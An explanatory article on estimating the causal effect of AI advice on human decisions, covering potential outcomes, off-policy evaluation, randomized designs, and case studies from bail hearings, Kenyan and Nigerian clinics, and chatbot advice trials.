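# Estimating how people would have acted under advice an AI never gave

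## What a record of delivered advice leaves out

An AI adviser recommends a course of action to a person, who then makes the decision. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about pensions, a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail, and a tool that identifies promising applicants for a hiring manager. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked an AI for financial advice, probably more than consult a human adviser.

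The company that runs an AI adviser usually keeps a log of what each person asked, what the adviser recommended and what the person did. The log doesn't include what the same person would have done after different advice, or after none. The adviser's influence is the difference between that missing decision and the recorded one. For example, a user who moves her savings into a fund after the adviser recommends it may have acted on the advice, or she may have made up her mind the day before.

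Statisticians and economists treat the missing decision as a problem of causal inference, the study of what an action changes. Computer scientists took up the problem because they wanted to know how a new recommender system would perform before switching it on, using only data from an older system. They call this task off-policy evaluation. The two literatures share much of their mathematics but less of their vocabulary, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) devotes a chapter to translating between them.

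### Potential decisions

A potential decision is what a given person would decide under a given piece of advice, whether or not anyone delivered that advice. It is a special case of the potential outcome, the basic concept in modern causal inference. *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, by Imbens and Rubin, explains potential outcomes with the example of taking an aspirin for a headache. One potential outcome is how your head would feel in an hour if you took the aspirin, and the other is how it would feel if you didn't. The effect of the aspirin on you is the comparison of the two, but you can observe only one of them, because you either take the aspirin or you don't.

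McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) apply the idea to advice in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. In their example, a manager decides whether to hire an applicant after a tool has recommended hiring, recommended against it, or made no recommendation. The manager has a potential decision for each of the three cases, and since each decision can be yes or no, there are eight possible patterns. One manager would hire the applicant whatever the tool recommended. Another would follow any recommendation and use her own judgement when there was none. A third would do the opposite of what the tool recommended.

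A savings assistant can advise a saver named Ruth either to move her savings into a fund or to leave them where they are. It advises her to leave them, and she does. She might have left them there whatever the advice, or she might have moved them if advised to. The log doesn't show which. Nobody can observe how the same unit responds to two rival causes, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

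Giving Ruth M next week would show how she would have responded to M instead of S only under two conditions, which Holland sets out. Her response to each piece of advice must not depend on when she hears it, and hearing S must not change how she later responds to M. Unlike a light switch, Ruth probably doesn't meet these conditions, because prices will have moved and she may be suspicious of an assistant that reverses itself within a week. Imbens and Rubin rule out this approach by definition, since they treat Ruth next week as a different unit from Ruth today. Finding another saver just like her is no easier, because researchers can't make savers look identical in every relevant respect, as laboratory scientists can with specimens.

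Researchers can still estimate the population's average response to M from the people who heard M, and its average response to S from the people who heard S. Holland calls this the statistical solution. It works only if both groups are representative of the population, and they usually aren't in the logs of an adviser that tailors its advice.

### A savings assistant with 1,000 users

Suppose Ruth's assistant has 1,000 users, 500 of them anxious about money and 500 confident. The numbers below are invented and leave out random variation, so every group behaves exactly as its probabilities imply.

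| | Anxious | Confident | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of moving savings after S | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Chance of moving savings after M | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Users who received M | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, users who moved | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| Users who received S | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, users who moved | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The assistant gives M to 20% of the anxious users and 80% of the confident ones. An analyst who has only the advice and the decisions sees that 310 of the 500 users who received M (62%) moved their savings, compared with 100 of the 500 who received S (20%). The difference is 42 percentage points. Holland calls such a difference the prima facie causal effect.

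The true average effect of hearing M instead of S is much smaller, at 15 percentage points. If all 1,000 users heard M, 50% would move (150 anxious and 350 confident users). If all heard S, 35% would move (50 anxious and 300 confident users).

The other 27 points come from who received which advice. The 500 people who received M were mostly confident, and half of them would have moved under S too (10 of the 100 anxious, 240 of the 400 confident). Only 20% of the people who did receive S moved, so the two groups would have differed by 30 points even if everyone had received S. The remaining 12 points are the actual effect of M on the people who received it. This is less than 15 because the assistant gave M mainly to confident users, and M shifts their decisions by 10 points, compared with 20 for anxious users.

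Real advisers sort their users in much the same way. In research that MIT Sloan describes, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice and fed the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model recommended fewer shares when the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man". The wording of the requests mattered more than this label, accounting for about two thirds of the gap in simulated wealth between advice on women's requests and advice on men's. Men tended to use words like "crypto" and "growth", and women words like "family" and "grocery". In a log of such conversations, the people who received bold advice would be those who already talk like investors, so an analyst comparing bold advice with cautious advice would also be comparing two kinds of people.

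A factor that affects both the advice and the response, as confidence does here, is a confounder. Chatbot logs contain many. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) imagine a chatbot that gives factual answers to users with homework and other kinds of answers to users with relationship trouble. If the homework users are also keener, factual answers and engagement will be correlated in the log, even though adding facts to the relationship answers might have no effect or might annoy people.

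### Advice policies, policy value and bandit feedback

An advice policy is the rule, possibly random, that an adviser uses to pick its advice for each case, for example "M to 20% of the anxious and 80% of the confident". The logging policy is the one that was running when the data were collected. A target policy is one that was not running but whose effect somebody wants to know. A natural target here is "M to everyone".

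The value of a policy is the average decision or outcome if it advised everyone. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, define it as an expected reward, where the reward can be any yes-or-no response such as a click. With the reward set to 1 for a user who moves her savings and 0 for one who does not, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(a, x)

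where p(x) is the share of users of kind x, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives advice a to such a user, and μ(a, x) is the chance that the user then moves. For the logging policy the sum is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.41, which matches the 410 movers in the log. "M to everyone" has a value of 0.50 and "S to everyone" 0.35. "Value" is a technical word in this usage. A higher value here means more people in the fund, and whether the fund was good for them is a separate matter.

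The 0.41 is the only figure that can be counted directly from the log, because the log shows the response only to the option that the adviser chose. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where a gambler learns what the lever she pulled pays out but nothing about the others. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* describes this situation formally.

In that 2011 paper, each person is drawn together with a reward for every option. The policy picks one option, and the data include only the reward for that option.

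Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that a log of this kind is biased, because the options the old policy favoured fill most of it, and incomplete, because the responses to the other options are missing. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a researcher who has the correct answer to a question can score any guess, including guesses that no system ever made. More data of the same sort will not help, because with a million users the naive gap would still be 42 points, only with a narrower margin of error.

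### Questions that sound alike

"Did the advice make a difference?" can't be answered until we specify what the advice is being compared with. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and Imbens and Rubin show how easily people forget to name the other one. Suppose someone says that a woman got a good job because she went to college. The effect of college depends on what she would have done otherwise, such as joining the army or an artists' colony. In the savings example, 15 points is the effect of M only relative to S.

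The effect of M relative to no advice is a different number, which can't be estimated from the 1,000 entries because the assistant gave everyone either M or S. Estimating it also requires specifying what "no advice" means. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The chatbot users were no better at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. This study compared chatbots with search engines and common knowledge, and the same chatbots might have looked useful compared with no source of help at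 all. Today, a person who loses access to one AI may also open another or ask a friend.

A case in which the adviser gives no advice also differs from a world without the adviser, and McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the two. A hiring manager who knows that the tool usually comments may take the lack of a comment as a hint, or may look harder at the applicant because she got no help. Her decision can then differ from the one she would have made if the company had never bought the tool.

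The effect of replacing one adviser with another is the difference between their policy values. A new assistant that says M to everyone would raise the share of movers from 41% to 50%. The increase is 9 points rather than 15 because half of the users already hear M. This estimate assumes that people would respond to M as they do now. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that the response to a recommendation can depend on the whole rule behind it. For example, a manager has little reason to pay attention to a tool that recommends hiring every applicant. Similarly, an anxious user who learns that the assistant tells everyone to move into the fund may disregard the advice.

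Ruth is anxious, and for anxious users the effect of M is 20 points, which means that 20 more in every 100 of them would move. We can't tell from this whether Ruth is among the 20. Holland notes that if the effect varies a good deal from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, however carefully somebody estimates it. Rawat likewise distinguishes estimating what would happen under a different policy from working out what this individual would have done, given everything that did happen to her. The second task requires a fully specified causal model of how her decision came about.

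### Which response to measure

A study of advice could measure whether Ruth says she intends to move her savings, whether she reports a month later that she moved them, whether her bank records the transfer, or whether the transfer turns out to be good or bad for her. The choice of endpoint can change the study's conclusion.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Participants who then said they wished to sign could go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address, and only those who finished every step counted as signers. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points over a neutral chat. The versions of the AI that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that most increased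 signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Supplying facts about the issue gives clearer evidence that the two effects differ, because it was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst of the eight at producing signatures.

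A study that measures only opinions or intentions may rank pieces of advice in the wrong order, though it need not get every comparison wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the advantage an AI had shown in changing attitudes carried over to an experiment where it competed with a professional canvassing firm for real charitable donations.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. This figure relies on self-report, and it doesn't measure the advice's effect, because some participants would have done the same thing without it. With the savings assistant, 310 users heard M and moved, and 400 heard S and stayed, so 71% followed the advice,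 but switching everyone from S to M would change the share of movers by only 15 percentage points.

Advice can also change a decision without improving it. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, taking the advice brought no gain in well-being. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail in a randomly chosen part of the cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5% when the judge did, a rise of 5.6 points. The rate of wrong decisions, such as demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, did not change. The judge's decisions alone would show that the algorithm had influence, but not whether it was worth keeping.

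### Three conditions for estimating the missing decisions

Among users who look the same in the log, the advice each user received must be independent of how that user would respond. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness or exchangeability. For example, the condition holds if the savings log marks each user as anxious or confident and the assistant chose its advice at random within each group. Among anxious users, 30% of those who received M moved their savings, compared with 10% of the others. Among confident users, the figures were 70% and 60%. The differences are 20 and 10 points, and because the groups are equal in size, the average is 15 points, which is the true effect. If the log doesn't record which users were anxious or confident, the analyst can't recover that number from the advice and decisions alone.

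A randomized trial secures independence by assigning treatments at random. Douglas and colleagues note that a logging policy also secures it when the policy's designer sets the probabilities and lets them depend only on the recorded context. But Rawat cautions that knowing the probabilities is not enough to establish independence. An analyst who knows that 20% of anxious users received M can still be misled if the assistant chose those users by the tone of their messages and the log left the messages out.

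Overlap is the requirement that any advice the target policy would give had some chance of being given in similar logged cases. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls it common support and writes it as

π(a | x) > 0 ⟹ π₀(a | x) > 0

for every piece of advice a and every kind of case x, with π the target policy and π₀ the logging policy. An adviser that always gives the same advice to the same kind of user breaks the condition for any target that would advise some of them differently, and advice that did not exist during logging breaks it as well. Had the assistant told every anxious user to stay put, the log would contain nothing about anxious users and M, and the figure of 50% for "M to everyone" would be a guess for half of the population. The value of "S to anxious users, M to confident ones" would be unaffected, because overlap concerns a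 pair of policies and a log can support one target and fail another. A tiny chance satisfies the formula without being much use. If 1% of the anxious users had received M, the analyst would have five people to learn from, of whom one or two would have moved. Methods that reweight the log magnify such handfuls, so they need more than the bare minimum.

Finally, there must be no spillover between people, meaning that the advice one person receives must not affect another person's decision. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two people in a room, where one person's headache persists unless the other takes an aspirin and stops complaining. Douglas and colleagues find the condition reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation but doubtful on social platforms. Savers also talk to each other. If the assistant tells a confident husband M and his anxious wife S, and he persuades her to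 move, the log will record her as someone who moved after S, which will shrink the measured effect of M.

Imbens and Rubin also assume that a treatment has no hidden versions. A fresh aspirin tablet and a stale one are different treatments, even if both are labelled "aspirin". Similarly, "move your savings into a fund" may be different advice when it comes with a warning about fees. Data do little to verify either assumption. Imbens and Rubin consider an experiment to measure spillover, the effect of one person's treatment on another, directly by putting people in rooms in pairs and giving aspirin to one member of half the pairs. This could work, but only on the assumption that what happens in one room does not affect the people in the next.

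## Show the advice to some decision-makers and withhold it from others

A randomized trial of advice is most informative when the adviser works out its advice for every case and only whether the decision-maker sees it is randomized. In such a trial, the savings assistant would still choose M for 100 anxious and 400 confident users, but half of each group, chosen at random, would not see the advice. Of the 250 who saw M, 155 would move their savings (15 of 50 anxious users and 140 of 200 confident ones). The other 250 would be the same mix of people, so comparing how many of them moved their savings with the 155 would show the effect of M relative to no advice.

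Recording the hidden advice lets an analyst compare users who saw M with users who would have seen it. If the company simply switched the assistant off for half of its users, the analyst could only compare all advised users with all unadvised ones. M may make people more likely to choose the fund while S makes them less likely, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. Hidden advice is easy to record when it is a risk score that a computer calculates from a file, and harder when it comes from a chatbot whose advice depends on what the user says next.

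### A judge who saw the recommendation half the time

The Dane County bail trial followed this plan. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risks. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a signed promise to return to court but no deposit.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the randomization. A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and staff calculated the assessment for each one. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Only the employee knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The counts below, for 1,891 people, come from the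 data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Of these, judge imposed cash bail | 149 (43%) | 173 (52%) |
| Algorithm recommended a signature bond | 599 | 613 |
| Of these, judge imposed cash bail | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |
| All cases with cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
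| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the printout, so Imai and colleagues report little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But this is the net result of two shifts that nearly cancelled out. The printout made the judge more likely to impose cash bail when the algorithm recommended it, and somewhat less likely when the algorithm recommended a signature bond, although the second shift is small enough to be chance. Researchers can see these shifts only because staff also calculated recommendations for the odd-numbered cases. Those recommendations also allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to measure the 5.6-point rise in agreement between the judge and the algorithm (with a standard error of 2.0 points).

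*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concludes that they have so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. It points out that even a very accurate recommendation has little effect if judges routinely disregard it.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

It is harder to establish whether the judge decided better. If a judge releases someone on a signature bond and that person commits a new crime, the mistake appears in the court's records. But a judge may also demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and no record shows that mistake. Some people pay cash bail, go home and commit crimes, but we can't tell from this how they would have behaved under a signature bond.

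Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. It affects every adviser whose user approves or rejects cases. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Nobody can calculate the judge's error rate, either with the algorithm or without it, from such data, but Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomized trial gives the difference between the two rates. The figures here are for new crimes and come from the earlier version of the data that Imai and colleagues published.

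| Share of all cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, then a new crime (wrong release) | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime (right release) | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail (rightly or unnecessarily) | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Let θ be the share of all arrested people who would commit a new crime if the judge gave them a signature bond. The remaining share, 1 − θ, would not. Each of these harmless people either received a signature bond, which makes them a right release, or had to post cash, which makes them an unnecessary bail. Therefore

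unnecessary bails = 1 − θ − right releases

and the total error rate is

errors = wrong releases + 1 − θ − right releases.

This comes to 0.224 + 1 − θ − 0.524 = 0.700 − θ for the cases without the printout, and 0.213 + 1 − θ − 0.531 = 0.682 − θ for the cases with it. Both rates are unknown because θ is unknown. Without the printout, the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 22%, if everyone on cash bail would have offended, to 48%, if none of them would have.

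But the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with how dangerous a person is, so θ is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels θ and leaves a fall of just under 2 points. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated outcomes and adjusted for the arrested people's characteristics, found no significant change in errors for new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates. The same subtraction works for someone who thinks an unnecessary bail is half or twice as bad as a wrong release, because θ still cancels after weighting.

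The cancellation depends on the printout affecting the arrested person only through the judge's decision. If the judge told people that an algorithm had rated them dangerous, some might behave differently after release, and θ would no longer be equal in the two groups.

The definition of a mistake is also narrow, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, including people who would offend on cash bail too. Imai and colleagues try to separate those people from the ones cash bail would stop, but doing so requires stronger assumptions.

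### What if the algorithm decided alone?

The algorithm never set bail by itself in the trial, but its recommendations are on file for every case, so researchers can ask how many mistakes it would have made. Only the cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree matter for the comparison, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong.

In the 943 cases without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash. Their behaviour was recorded, so an analyst can count how often the judge and the algorithm were each right. The judge also demanded cash from 89 people for whom the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved on one is unknown. The judge was right about all 89 if every one of them would have offended, and the algorithm was right about all 89 if none would have. The difference between the two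 error counts can therefore vary by 178 cases, or about 19 percentage points.

The cases in which the judge saw the printout help narrow this range. Randomization makes the two groups alike in how many people the algorithm would release and in how many of those would offend. In the group with the printout, only 70 of the people the algorithm would release had to post cash. Fewer outcomes are therefore missing, and the range shrinks to 15 points or less.

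Even with so wide a range, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, whatever one assumes about the missing outcomes. Its overall error rate would also have been higher for new violent crimes. They gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a language model that played no part in the trial, and it was also harsher than the judge.

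### Cases, professionals or sites

Randomizing by case meant that the same judge decided cases both with and without the printout, so a lenient judge could not end up in one group and a strict one in the other. The disadvantage is that after reading a few hundred printouts, a judge may learn what the algorithm penalizes and apply that knowledge to the cases without one. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the algorithm's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that such spillover did not occur. They kept only each defendant's first case, so a printout could not influence a later decision about the same defendant, but judges could still learn from printouts about other defendants.

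The alternative is to give the advice to some professionals and not to others. This is a form of cluster randomization, which randomly assigns whole groups of cases, here all the cases of one professional. It makes estimates less precise because one doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes, so 90 patients of one doctor provide less information than 90 patients of 90 doctors. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how much cases in the same cluster resemble each other.

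In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues planned a trial in Kenyan clinics with about 90 patients per clinician and a multiplier of 1.5. That multiplier makes the trial 50% larger, even though it implies only a slight resemblance (a ρ of about 0.006).

Professionals in the same building also talk to each other, so advice shown to one can reach a colleague who was not meant to see it. Randomizing whole sites would prevent this, but the trial had only 16 clinics, with roughly 560 patients each. If patients of the same clinic resembled each other as much as patients of the same clinician, the multiplier would be about 4. Clinics also serve different populations, and with eight in each arm, chance could easily put the clinics from poorer districts in the same arm.

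### Two studies of AI Consult

The tool in the Kenyan trial, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes as she writes them. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green light means the tool has flagged nothing, and a yellow light means there is advice the clinician can open. A red light is a warning she must acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to follow it. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors.

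*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", analysing the notes and logging its warnings without showing them to the clinician.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. They made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with about 35% for clinicians without the tool. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

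The shadow data show that the software did little by itself at first. Early in the familiarization month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so clinicians who could see the warnings were mostly not acting on them. Penda made the tool faster, coached its users and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving warnings. That share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The 13% is therefore the combined effect of the tool and Penda's management campaign, and a clinic that only installed the software might gain much less.

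Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and randomly assigned the officers to work with or without the tool. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

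The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably reversed because the two groups were, by chance, spread unevenly over the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 of the patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, a figure that does not reveal the higher raw rate.

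The results of the two studies are compatible, since both found better notes and neither found clearly healthier patients. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts rate 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said eight days later that they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

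Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large improvement for any tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. If each diagnostic error raised the chance of treatment failure by 2 percentage points, preventing five to six errors per 100 visits would prevent about one failure per 1,000 visits, and a trial would need about 250,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably.

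A less flattering explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The tool criticizes the clinician's notes and the experts grade them, so a clinician can get less criticism and better grades by writing more.

### Clinicians who remember the warnings

Clinicians with the tool also changed what they did in a visit before any warning appeared. The tool's first response was red in 45% of their visits at the start of the 2025 study and 35% by the end. In the shadow group, the share stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes.

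Clinicians who see red warnings learn to avoid the easy mistakes, which is good for patients but makes the data harder to analyse. The visits that still trigger a warning then differ between the clinicians who see warnings and those who don't. This complicates the comparison Korom and colleagues made between visits where the clinician saw a red warning and shadow visits where the tool logged one silently, which found 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors when the clinician saw the warning. Only a comparison of all visits keeps the protection of randomization.

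People also keep what they learn from the advice after a trial ends. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their first patient on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics. Penda employed just over 100 clinical officers, and about half of them had been using the tool. Many of the officers in the new control group had therefore probably been reading its warnings the week before. Some may also have known an earlier version, which Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues evaluated across 16 Kenyan clinics in the summer of 2024 (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). If the officers kept their improved habits, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had already learned from it, and it would understate the tool's effect on new users. An overseer who will later want an untrained comparison group has to withhold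 the advice from some people from the start.

Shadow mode could have helped check this by showing how often the control group's first drafts would have triggered a red warning. But Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as disabled for the control group and mention no hidden outputs. Running the same model on the control group's saved notes would be a partial substitute, because those notes are finished and the tool comments on drafts.

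### A plan before the advice and a plan after it

Another design gets both decisions from the same person about the same case. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used it with 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a complete care plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and treated them. Later the physician graded both plans, which were labelled A and B in random order, without being told which was which.

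After seeing the advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and they said the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that figure by less than 1 point, which could be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the health workers also ordered more useless tests.

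The advice had similarly mixed effects on laboratory testing. It led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections, nearly all of which came back negative.

The study also bears on whether better notes mean better care. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the written plans for 59 of them. In their judgement, the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. In the judgement of the physicians who had examined these patients, the drop was only 4 points and not significant. The researchers picked these patients because their plans looked especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the figures do not describe patients in general.

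The gap fits the suspicion that language models improve what reviewers read more than they improve patients' care. But much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, so another possible explanation is that the academic physicians better understood the long-term danger.

The design measures influence by comparing each patient with themselves, so differences between patients cancel out, and a few hundred cases can reveal effects that would otherwise take thousands to detect. It also shows which individual decisions changed, whereas a trial that shows advice to half of the clinicians reveals only the average difference between the two halves. Abaluck and colleagues could therefore see that health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

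The drawback is that the second decision comes from someone who has already made the first. A health worker who has written down a plan may defend it against advice she would perhaps have followed had it come earlier. Or she may have rushed the first plan because she knew help was coming. She might also have caught some of her own mistakes on a second look without advice, but nobody in the study took one. The 54% therefore mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of reconsidering. One remedy would be to ask a random share of health workers to reconsider their plans without any comments from the model.

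For ethical reasons, the health workers' plans did not affect the patients' treatment, so the study also cannot show how either plan would have turned out.

The shadow data from Kenya indicate roughly how much people correct unprompted. In the shadow group, the tool's first response was red in 45–50% of visits and its last response in only about 40%, although no clinician there saw a warning. Among clinicians with the tool, by the end of the study, the share fell from 35% at the first response to 20% at the last. Comparing only those two figures would attribute the whole 15-point drop to the warnings, including corrections that the clinicians would have made anyway. It would also leave out the improvement in their first drafts, which were already better because of warnings they had seen in earlier weeks.

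## Vary what a chatbot advises and follow what people do

Researchers can randomize a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts. They might instruct it to promote a particular fund to one group of users and to talk only about the user's hobbies with another. People then chat freely, and the researchers compare what the groups do afterwards. They randomize the prompt because they can't prepare the advice before the conversation and hide it from half of the users, the way the court in Dane County did with its printouts.

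Two people whose chatbots have the same system prompt ask different questions and get different advice. Each prompt is therefore an advice policy, and a trial of this kind compares the values of policies rather than measuring the effect of any particular sentence.

### A chat about a problem or a chat about a hobby

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran their trial of personal advice with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o.

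Eight of the versions discussed the participant's chosen topic. They combined three yes-or-no choices about the system prompt: whether it stressed safety, whether it asked for concrete actions instead of general advice, and whether it included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. This 2×2×2 factorial design uses every participant in all three comparisons. Each version had only about 256 users, but estimating the effect of personalization means comparing all four personalized versions with the other four, with about 1,000 people on each side. The design can also show whether one feature works only in combination with another.

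The ninth version was the control, in which people talked about a hobby or interest. The researchers could not have asked the same question of a control group that talked to nobody, because that group would have had no advice to follow. People in the hobby version also talked to the same friendly chatbot for 20 minutes, so the comparison removes the effect of the chat itself.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported what they had done. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, because GPT-4o gives advice about those too, at 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The estimated effect of the advice conditions is the difference, 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Personalization raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the interval for this effect only just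 excludes zero. Prompts for safety or for concrete actions made no detectable difference.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so a trial that ended with the chat would have missed that the harm was temporary.

### What a following rate measures

The two groups reported on different advice, and trying a new board game is easier than asking for a promotion. To measure how the advice changed decisions, the researchers would have needed to ask everyone about the same actions, for example whether they had applied for a job or seen a doctor since the conversation.

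Comparing two following rates can mislead even when the advice is simple. Suppose the savings assistant gave M to a random half of its users and S to the other half. Of those who heard M, 50% would follow it by moving their savings, and of those who heard S, 65% would follow it by staying put. The higher rate doesn't make S more persuasive, because most savers stay put without much encouragement. If neither M nor S had any influence, the two rates would add up to 100%, since every saver either moves or stays. They add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points are the effect of M relative to S.

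Self-report adds another uncertainty, because people forget what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. If a fifth of the people who ignored the advice in each group claimed to have followed it, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 16. But people may be more embarrassed to admit ignoring advice about their marriage than advice about their garden. If only the people with personal problems made false claims at that rate, the study could measure a gap of about 8 points even though both groups had followed the advice equally often.

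The effect of personalization is smaller but easier to interpret, because everyone in that comparison had discussed a personal problem. Even so, personalized advice may have been easier to carry out or closer to what the person already planned.

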